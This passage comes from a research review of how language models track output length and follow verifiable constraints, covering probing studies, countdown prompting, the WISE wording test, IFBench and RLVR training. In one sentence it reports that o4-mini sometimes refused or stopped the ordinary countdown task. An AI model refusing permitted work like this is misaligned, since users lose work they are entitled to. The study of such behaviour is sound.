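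Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses the count. Removing it from the activations had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. In one example, replacing the count for a 42-character line with counts for other lengths changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar test, in which removing the count raised the average error in placing line breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters for lines 150 characters wide but had little effect at smaller widths.

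A count that a probe can read very well may still be too rough for an exact limit. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku ran only up to 150, and a second set of probes was still off by about five characters. Line breaking is also common in pre-training text, whereas exact word counts are rare.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found the clearest case of models encoding the right count but not using it in their answers. They asked seven models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15 words. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%. When a model answered wrongly, a probe of its internal activations still recovered the right number in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The errors also followed patterns, such as some Qwen models often replacing an odd number with a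 nearby even one.

Three of these models were almost always right when they had to write out a numbered list before answering. But a probe trained on lists of up to 10 items was never right on lists of 11 to 15, and predicted about 10 every time. Success on short lists therefore doesn't imply that the same count extends to hundreds of words.

Together, these studies suggest that models already have some internal representation of length, so LARFT may make an existing estimate more accurate or connect it more closely to the decision to stop. To tell these apart, researchers could interrupt a model halfway through a 300-word answer, replace its internal count with the one for 280 words, and see whether it starts to conclude. If LARFT strengthens the connection, a model trained with it should react more than one trained without it. If LARFT mainly improves the estimate, both models should react,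 but a probe for length should be more accurate on the LARFT-trained model, even when the prompt is held fixed.

### How far current models can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how many items each of 205 models can count exactly. They asked each model to count the items in increasingly long strings such as "a, a, a". A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which its answers are more often wrong than right. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning.

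Newer models aren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, while Opus 4.7 reached fewer than 160 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Reasoning made no difference to the median across 77 models tested with and without it, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes don't help because the model can't tell which of the identical items it has already counted.

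Seven of these models also wrote the military planning briefs in MA-Bench, which sets a limit of 3,000 words. The capacities below are those with reasoning switched off, where the catalogue lists that setting.

| Model | Counting capacity | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 518 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 0 of 30 |
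| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 4 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 17 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36 | 23 of 30 |

Claude Opus 5 can count about twice as far as Sonnet 5 but broke the limit far more often. None of the models can count anywhere near 3,000 items, so those that stayed within the limit must have used another method, such as a rough estimate or a plan for each section. LARFT's results also support this, since Qwen2.5-7B can count only 12 items but, after training, missed its target lengths by about 11% on average.

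The measure is limited because it uses repeated letters rather than prose. Changing the symbol or the separator can also alter a model's measured capacity severalfold. Separating the letters with a section sign instead of a comma reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity from 89 to 19. Two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%.

Dai and Fan then probed six open-weight models and found that whether the count is missing or just unused may depend on the list's length. Below its capacity, each model had a readable count, and shifting that count at every item position changed the answer in three of the six. Above capacity, activations in the early layers still rose with the true number, though more slowly than before, and no layer contained the exact count. This suggests that the right number may be present for a short list but fail to reach the answer, while for a long list the model seems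 to represent only the approximate length.

### Writing the count into the answer

A model can track length without an accurate internal count if it writes the count in its output. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) does this with a prompt and no training. The model writes a numbered marker before every word, counting down from the target to zero, so a four-word answer would look like `<4> Cats <3> sleep <2> all <1> day. <0>`. At each step, the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote. A program then removes the markers.

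Xie and Lee asked models for texts on any topic, each with an exact target length between 1 and 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 hit the target 1.9% of the time with a plain request and 94.2% with the countdown, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.7% to 86.8%. The results were weaker on MT-Bench-LI, where they turned the word limits into exact targets and an LLM judge also scored the quality of the answers.

| Plain request → countdown | Exact length | Average error in words | Quality score |
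|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% → 74.9% | 9.9 → 2.7 | 4.84 → 4.06 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% → 63.4% | 11.0 → 1.6 | 5.24 → 5.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% → 73.7% | 14.9 → 7.6 | 5.73 → 5.03 |
| o4-mini | 46.9% → 80.6% | 2.8 → 28.5 | 4.63 → 4.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% → 40.6% | 23.0 → 463.6 | 3.65 → 3.98 |

The abstract reports that GPT-4.1 matched the exact length on this test more than 95% of the time with quality preserved, but the results tables show 74.9% and a clear loss of quality. For some models, the countdown also made the remaining failures much worse. Qwen3-8B hit the exact length far more often, but its average error grew twentyfold. o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers, perhaps because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

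Markers also make answers slower and more expensive to generate. A 1,000-word answer needs 1,000 markers, each taking at least one token and probably two or three, so the output may be about three times as long. The markers count towards any token cap, which makes long targets harder to reach. On LIFEBench's exact targets, the countdown reduced GPT-4.1's average deviation from 22% to 6%, but only 39.1% of its answers had exactly the right length.

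Part of the loss in quality is avoidable. Xie and Lee had GPT-4.1 first write a draft freely and then revise it with the countdown in the same response. Quality rose to 5.33, higher than with the plain request, and 66.9% of the answers had the exact length. Writing the draft uses still more tokens.

An external program can also do the counting. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inserts the current length at the end of each sentence, along with SFT that teaches the model to use this feedback. Counting words takes a program almost no time, but the system has to interrupt generation to insert the number, which can cause delays for providers that batch many users' requests.

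## The same word limit in different wordings (WISE)

Xie and Lee's countdown raises compliance by changing what the model has to write. Rewording the limit, a much smaller change, can also make a large difference. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation), a set of 100 short requests such as naming the largest planet in the solar system. Each request has a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words.

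The team ran thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and collected three answers for every combination of model, request and wording. They varied the wording of the limit but kept each model's settings and the verifier the same.

When asked to "Answer using exactly N words", the eleven models in the main results hit the target only 49.5% of the time. Most misses were small, averaging about 1.4 words. Models should be able to hit targets this short, since the median model in Dai and Fan's test could count 50 items.

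### Twelve wordings of one limit

The results come from three runs. The plain wording scored 49.5% in the first, 49.2% in the second and 54.9% in the third, a control experiment with nine models. The table compares each of the other wordings with the plain one from the same run.

| Wording | Run | Compliance | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | First | 50.1% | +0.7 |
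| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | First | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | Control | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | First | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | First | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | Second | 36.9% | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | Second | 34.0% | −15.2 |
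| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | Control | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | First | 28.9% | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | Second | 25.2% | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | Second | 18.7% | −30.5 |

Negation can't fully explain why some wordings did worse. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" is a double negative and did as well as the plain wording. In the control experiment, the affirmative sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, nearly as low as "Avoid using any number of words other than N" in the same run (33.8%). Zhan and colleagues conclude that instruction length, the position of the number, sentence structure and negation all matter.

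The position of the number probably isn't the explanation either. In "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", the number also comes late (tenth of eleven words), yet compliance fell by only 6.7 points.

The table suggests a simpler pattern, in which wordings closer to "exactly N words" lose fewer points. The three that contain that phrase lost at most 6.7 points. Those with "N words" but no "exactly" lost 8.6 to 15.2, and those where "words" doesn't follow the number lost 18.2 to 30.5. The closest comparison is between "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" and "Do not use more or fewer than N words". Both have nine words, start with "Do not" and put the number eighth, but their scores differ by 11 points.

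Perhaps models have seen "exactly N words" so often in training that they respond to the phrase itself. The team didn't choose the wordings to test this idea, so the pattern is only suggestive. Adding "exactly" and "words" to the difficult sentences one at a time would be a better test.

Models can also follow some negative instructions well. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models describe a word without using certain related words, as in the game Taboo. Gemma-3-4B complied 98.5% of the time when the prompt listed the banned words, compared with 34.0% when it didn't. A ban on particular words specifies what to leave out, whereas "Avoid using any number of words other than N" bans every length but one.

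The wording also affected how models missed the target. In the second run, "Avoid using any number of words other than N" roughly doubled the share of answers that were too long, from 19.3% to 38.4%, and hardly changed the share that were too short. "Use no word count except N" often made answers too short instead. Under that wording, 9.3% of answers had at most two words, compared with 0.5% under the plain wording. When asked for five words about the largest planet, DeepSeek Chat wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain wording but only "Jupiter" under "Use no word count except N".

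### Differences between models

The first three columns of results come from the first run and the last from the second.

| Model | Answer using exactly N words | Do not use more or fewer than N words | Avoid using any number of words other than N | Use no word count except N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.3% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 67.0% | 43.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
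| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.3% | 39.0% | 44.0% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.0% | 29.7% | 38.0% | 31.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 38.3% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% | 38.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 36.3% | 28.7% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.3% | 17.3% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 26.7% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Small | 24.7% | 7.7% | 10.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 5.7% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
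| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.7% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The hardest wording differed between models. Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well with "Avoid using any number of words other than N" as with the plain wording, but in the control experiment its compliance fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number came at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance didn't fall when the number came last, but it dropped 17 points with the "Avoid" wording.

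As a result, the ranking of models depends on the wording. Under "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that could be ranked under both wordings changed order, and Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth. Under the other four wordings in the second run, between 7.4% and 18.5% of such pairs changed order.

Some of these reversals are noise. Several models have nearly the same score, so 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed order even between the two runs of the plain wording. The 7.4% for "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" is therefore not evidence that wording affects rankings, but the 24.1% is probably too large to be chance alone.

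Scores for the same model can also shift between runs. With the plain wording, DeepSeek Chat scored 36.3%, 34.0% and 49.3% in the three runs. The provider may have changed the model between runs, because the team called it through a general name that can point to different versions over time. Comparisons within a run are therefore safer than comparisons between runs.

### Other constraints and the human check

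Zhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other constraints. Six models took part in all four tests.

| Average of six models | Positive wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word count | 47.2% | 35.3% | 22.6% |
| A keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| JSON with fixed keys and no other text | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

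On the keyword constraint, models mostly failed by leaving the keyword out, perhaps because they took the negative wordings as a ban on it. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3% with the "Avoid" wording, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly. Among the three counting constraints, wording mattered least for the range of 8 to 12 words, where an answer can be a word or two off its intended length and still pass.

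For JSON, the "Avoid" wording scored highest. The team takes this as evidence that the direction of the effect depends on the constraint, but the gain comes entirely from GPT-4o mini, which went from 7.0% to 55.0%. Without it, the average would fall slightly, from 14.3% to 13.7%. Four of the other models scored 6% or less with every wording, mainly because the verifier couldn't parse their output. In the published examples, the JSON was inside a Markdown code block.

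To check that people understand the wordings the same way, the team asked five annotators whether each instruction required exactly N words. They judged the plain wording and the five others from the second run, each with four target lengths. All 20 judgments were "yes" for the plain wording and for "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models complied with that second wording 12.2 points less often than with the plain one. The other four wordings got 18 or 19 "yes" judgments out of 20.

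This is good evidence that the instructions are understandable, but the question gave annotators the intended reading. Asking them to state the permitted lengths in their own words would have been a harder test. The check also left out "Do not use more or fewer than N words", although that wording is hardly ambiguous.

### How the test settings affect the scores

The team capped outputs at 120 tokens and ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off. A 12-word answer fits easily within this cap, but a model that reasons first may run out of tokens before answering. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) raised its cap from 256 to 2,048 tokens for GPT-5.5 because the model's reasoning tokens count towards the cap.

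With reasoning, the scores for exact counts might be much higher. NC Bench (2026), a small independent benchmark, asked GPT-5.5 with reasoning to open a murder mystery in sentences of exactly ten words, and in the one published run every sentence had ten words. On NC Bench's *Word Counting* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.56% and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 94.65%. The tasks differ from those in WISE, but the results suggest that 49.5% understates how reliably the best models of 2026 can meet a short exact count.

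But reasoning doesn't help with every constraint. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, compliance rose by 5.3 points for constraints that require planning or counting, including word counts, but fell by 8.5 points for exact local rules such as a ban on commas. The fall was much smaller when comparing answers of similar length.

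WISE's verifier counts words by splitting the whole visible answer at whitespace, so headings, Markdown symbols and introductory remarks can add to the count. It could therefore fail some answers that a reader would accept, but this doesn't explain the wording effects. In the second run, openings such as "Here is" appeared in fewer than 0.4% of answers under every wording.

The two Gemini models are missing from the main figures because their saved answers were very short whatever the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.9 words when asked for 12 and never hit a target above five. Including both models would lower the average for the plain wording from 49.5% to 43.1%.

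Zhan and colleagues found no evidence that the cap had cut these answers off, since none had more than 15 tokens. But hidden reasoning may have used up the remaining tokens. In *Incomplete text output*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in the middle of a word under a 200-token cap, and someone replied that the cap covers both the reasoning and the answer. The WISE team didn't keep the raw responses, so the cause is unclear, and the scores are weak evidence of how well Gemini models can follow a word limit.

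### Milder changes in IFEval++

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on more ordinary variations. Their benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine versions of each IFEval prompt. Three rephrase it, three add a compatible request, and three change the constraint or the task, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes every version.

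GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of prompts, and all ten versions for 78.4%. Drops like these can occur even if the wording has no effect. If GPT-5 failed 4.1% of all versions at random, it would pass all four versions only 85% of the time and all ten 66%.

To estimate the role of chance, Dong and colleagues also gave four models each original prompt ten times. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten attempts for 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% when the ten attempts used different versions of the prompt. The gap of about 15 points is a rough estimate of how much changing the prompt increased failures, because the repeated attempts used more random sampling. The gap also includes the effects of added requests and altered constraints, so the effect of rephrasing alone is probably smaller.

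Word-count constraints were among the less stable ones for most of the models examined in detail. GPT-5 met them in 96.0% of prompt versions, and in all ten versions for 88.0% of prompts. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.1% and 40.0%. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

IFEval++ suggests that strong models handle ordinary rephrasing fairly well, at least when the limit allows some leeway. WISE combines exact targets with several sentences that few users would write, so its largest drops probably exceed what users typically see. Still, "Do not use more or fewer than N words" is a natural way to state a limit, and it lowered scores by 10 points.

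### What a score from one template measures

A benchmark that words every limit the same way measures both how well a model controls length and how it responds to that wording. In the WISE control experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 leads by more than 20 points with the plain wording but comes fifth of nine when the number is at the end. Both rankings are valid, but a benchmark with only one of these templates would show only one of them. The same caution applies to the main LIFT results, since training and testing used one template.

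Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over several wordings, the lowest score, and the gap between the best and worst. These figures are more informative than a single score, but they still depend on which wordings the researchers choose. The same eleven models averaged 42.5% over the six wordings in the first run and 32.0% over the six in the second, although their scores for the plain wording were almost the same in both. To reflect ordinary use, an average would have to weight each wording by how often people write it, which WISE doesn't measure.

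Training on varied wordings may reduce the problem. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to new variants of IFEval prompts, the share of prompts it passed in all ten versions rose from 34.8% to over 45%. Training on a general instruction dataset slightly lowered that share. But the new variants came from the same original prompts as the test, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar requests.

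## Rewards from automatic checks and constraints unseen in training (IFBench)

In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI introduced RLVR as the last training stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. Part of that stage rewarded the models for meeting constraints of the kind found in IFEval, but the gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% on IFEval after SFT and 81.1% after DPO. RLVR raised this by 1.3 points, to 82.4%.

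Pyatkin and colleagues later gave the DPO version of that model more varied RLVR training and reached 92.2%. They also asked whether such gains extend to constraints absent from the training data. A model that does well on IFEval may have learned a general skill of working out what a requirement demands and meeting it, or it may have learned 25 separate habits, one for each type of constraint in the test.

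There was reason to suspect the second, because IFEval's constraint types are public and developers train on them. Pyatkin and colleagues cite Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, which describes making training data by adding constraints from IFEval's list to synthetic instructions. By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, so the test no longer separated strong models from weak ones very well.

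### A test with 58 new constraints

IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of verifiable constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of the constraints by asking users of language models what they had tried, and wrote others to cover skills such as counting, copying and formatting. A few are ordinary, such as a word count between two limits, but many are difficult or odd. One bans consecutive words that start with the same letter, another allows only words whose length is a prime number, and a third requires two statements for every question.

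The team attached one or two of these constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, using only conversations withheld from its public release. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Scoring follows IFEval, with a strict and a loose check.

Models that did well on IFEval did much worse on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues report scores below 50% for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later ran both tests on several large models and found the following strict prompt-level accuracies.

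| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 39.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.5% | 36.3% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 83.4% | 29.3% |

The number of constraints can't explain the gap, since IFEval's prompts have up to three and IFBench's have at most two. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but the team also chose IFBench's constraints for their difficulty. For example, writing ten palindromes of at least five letters would be hard even for a model with no exposure to IFEval. The gap therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and the team's training experiments are a better guide to how much each one matters.

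### Training on constraints with automatic rewards

For training, the team wrote 29 more constraint types, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They attached random selections of these to instructions from Tülu 3's SFT data, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that the training set they released has 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each.

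The reward for an answer to a prompt with $n$ constraints is a sum:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, m_i \, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the verifier's result for constraint $i$, and developers can use the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ to make some constraints count for more. If both are 1 for every constraint, the reward is the number of constraints met. Suppose four answers to a five-constraint prompt meet 5, 4, 3 and 2 constraints. Under GRPO, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The second answer misses one constraint, but training still makes it more likely because its advantage is positive. If only full compliance were rewarded, it would have the same negative advantage as the two worse answers.

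The next table compares the Tülu model before and after this training. The last column gives results for a Qwen2.5-7B base model that the team trained to reason before answering.

| | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Same model after RLVR on constraints | Qwen2.5-7B base after RLVR on constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IFEval** | 81.1% | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| Upper and lower case | 82.9% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Format | 94.2% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
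| Keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| Length | 68.6% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| **IFBench** | 25.5% | 44.6% | 53.7% |
| Counting | 45.3% | 53.1% | 67.7% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Word-level rules | 7.0% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Sentence-level rules | 13.3% | 36.7% | 71.1% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for the Tülu model, with scores rising from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. These starting scores belong to the finished Tülu 3 model, and the results tables list 45.9% for a Qwen model.

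Length had been the Tülu model's weakest category on IFEval and improved the most, by about 21 points. But on the new constraints, counting improved the least, by about 8 points. IFBench's counting category covers things like pronouns, numbers and people's names as well as words, so learning to write about 300 words may not help a model much when it has to include exactly seven numbers.

Compliance with word-level rules improved most, from 7.0% to 48.1%. The training and test constraints aren't completely separate, so this large gain is weaker evidence of a general skill than it would otherwise be. One constraint, putting a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, appears in both published lists with essentially the same wording. Several others are closely related. For example, the model trains on including one palindrome and is tested on including ten, and it trains on copying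 a span of text by character position and is tested on copying a span by word position.

The duplicate is only one of 58 types, so it can account for little of the overall gain of 19 points. The related types may have contributed more. The result still shows some generalisation, because a model must generalise to go from one palindrome to ten, but that is easier than handling a constraint unlike anything in training.

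These gains also had a cost in how well the answers served the original request, so the accuracy figures alone overstate the improvement.

### How far the training carries over

In another experiment, the team tested how general the learned behaviour is by keeping the constraint types the same and changing only their numbers. For example, they trained models on maximums of 20 to 40 sentences and tested them on maximums of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did about as well as those trained on the exact range, and often better.

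This suggests that the models partly learned particular values, but the sentence example has another likely explanation. Many ordinary answers have fewer than 20 sentences, so a limit of 30 would rarely cause a failure. When every sampled answer passes, GRPO provides no training signal. Training on such loose limits may therefore have taught the models little, even if they could have generalized to other numbers. LIFT offers some support for this explanation. Its limits were tight enough to reverse preferences, and the trained models followed limits much smaller than most of those used in training.

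A second experiment left whole categories of constraint out of training. IFEval scores fell most without the length or keyword constraints. Leaving out format or case constraints barely changed accuracy, which stayed near 89.65%. So practice with keywords, formats and capital letters doesn't seem to teach a model to control length, which fits the idea of separate habits. The format result is less informative because the starting model already met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints and had little left to learn from them.

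Pyatkin and colleagues also varied how many of IFEval's 25 constraint types they added to the 29 in IFTrain, from 5 to all 25. Adding more raised the IFEval score but changed the IFBench score much less. Training on a constraint type therefore helps mostly with that type. The researchers still find that training on a larger and more varied set of constraints improves generalisation.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, although neither test has prompts with more than three. Combining constraints may force a model to attend to each one separately, since no single memorised style of answer will satisfy them all. A simpler possibility is that a prompt with six constraints gives six times as much practice as a prompt with one. To tell which explanation is right, the team would have had to keep the total number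 of constraints fixed instead of the number of prompts.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on verifier-labelled pairs, using the same prompts and starting checkpoints for both. Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with their own training data. All figures are strict accuracies.

| Study and starting model | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, GRPO | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, GRPO |
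|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 76.9% | 85.8% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| Pyatkin and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 79.7% | 89.7% | 29.3% | 30.6% |
| Hong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.1% | 81.6% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

In the first study, GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. The 1.3-point lead is four prompts out of 300, which could easily be chance. The training data included IFEval's constraint types, so GRPO's clear advantage was on constraint types the model was trained on.

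However, the choice of prompts probably lowered GRPO's score. A DPO pair requires at least one fully compliant answer, and the five models that supplied the answers complied fully only 6% to 26% of the time. They also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Among the prompts they got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO doesn't need ready-made answers and can train on the harder prompts, but for a fair comparison the team restricted it to the 31,751 prompts that had yielded pairs. Starting from the same DPO model, GRPO scored 30.6% on IFBench with those prompts, compared with 44.6% in the full training run. The harder prompts may account for much of that difference, though the two runs may differ in other ways.

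In Hong and colleagues' results, by contrast, GRPO's lead is smaller on IFEval (2.5 points) than on IFBench (4.4 points). Their training constraints average 7.8 per instruction and follow a classification based on what real users ask for, not on either test's constraint list. This result would be expected if GRPO's large lead in the first study came from learning IFEval's templates especially well. However, each figure comes from a single run, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

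SFT on the same data helped less than either method. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 69.4% to 75.8% on IFEval and from 24.4% to 29.2% on IFBench.

In Pyatkin and colleagues' setup, DPO used answers from five other models, while GRPO used answers from the model being trained. This difference, rather than the reward itself, may explain some of GRPO's advantage.

### Reasoning and unfamiliar constraints

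Pyatkin and colleagues got better IFBench results from base models that they trained to reason before answering than from models that had already been trained to follow instructions and answered in their usual format.

| Model family | Base model with reasoning: IFEval | Base model with reasoning: IFBench | Instruction-trained: IFEval | Instruction-trained: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-trained version: Tülu 3 after DPO) | 88.2% | 54.1% | 92.2% | 44.6% |
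| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 53.7% | 89.1% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4% | 46.6% | 74.5% | 44.6% |

In all three families, the reasoning models did slightly worse on the familiar constraints and better on the new ones, perhaps because reasoning lets a model work out how to satisfy a rule it wasn't trained on. The advantage was especially large for sentence-level rules, such as making each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last. On these rules, the Qwen model scored 71.1% and the Tülu model 36.7%.

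However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the base models also had no earlier instruction training, could write up to 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048, and were trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Running the same trained model with and without reasoning would have been a cleaner test.

Two other papers from 2025 found that reasoning made compliance worse. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, which contains 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to international competition level. Each has one to three verifiable constraints, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing sentence. They tested 23 reasoning models, and the best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.71% of prompts. Model size predicted compliance poorly. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 44.05%,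 slightly more than a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (41.43%).

The team tested the effect of training on mathematics by training four Qwen2.5 models on problems where the only important reward was for a correct answer. The decline was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Qwen2.5-7B | All constraints met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.95% | 13.59% |
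| SFT on reasoning examples | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for format | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Fu and colleagues describe a consistent drop across the models, but for the other three, most of the differences are one or two points from a starting level of about 10%. That is only a few prompts, and the smallest model improved slightly with the format reward. None of this training rewarded the models for meeting constraints, so these results are evidence about training on mathematics alone. They don't show that learning to reason must make a model less compliant.

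The team's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning separates the constraint from the final answer, so the model may lose track of it. In their results, answers with longer reasoning complied less often. But the models also complied less on harder problems, which need longer reasoning, so this correlation is weak evidence about the effect of length itself.

Two of their interventions are more convincing. The more often they forced a small model to keep reasoning, by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop, the fewer constraints it met. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.81% to 59.29%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.00% to 63.81%. The repetition might have helped simply because it gave the instruction a second time, regardless of how far the original was from the answer.

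Results on the multi-turn version of IFBench also suggest that where a constraint appears may affect how well models follow it. In this version, the model sees a request, an answer to it, and a new message asking it to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. After constraint training on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on the multi-turn version and 45.9% on the ordinary one. The multi-turn version may be easier because the constraint comes last or because the task itself is already done. However, the Qwen base model with the same training scored lower on the multi-turn version (50.0%) than on the ordinary one (55.8%). Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the ordinary version to 54.8%.

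### Prompting a model to reason

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested reasoning differently, by asking models to think step by step before answering. They measured the share of constraints met on IFEval and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another. When told to reason, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench.

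| Constraints met on IFEval | Plain answer | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Most of these models had not been trained in long reasoning, and the losses were much smaller for those that had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its built-in reasoning on and 90.6% with it off. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, against 85.2% for the related V3, but the two also differ in their training, so this gap may not be due to reasoning.

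Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the outcome. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual word requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule like a word limit, or when the model added an explanation that broke a constraint.

They also measured how much attention the model paid to the constraint while writing. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Let $C$ be the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ when writing token $t$, averaged over the attention heads. The measure is the average weight on the constraint tokens:

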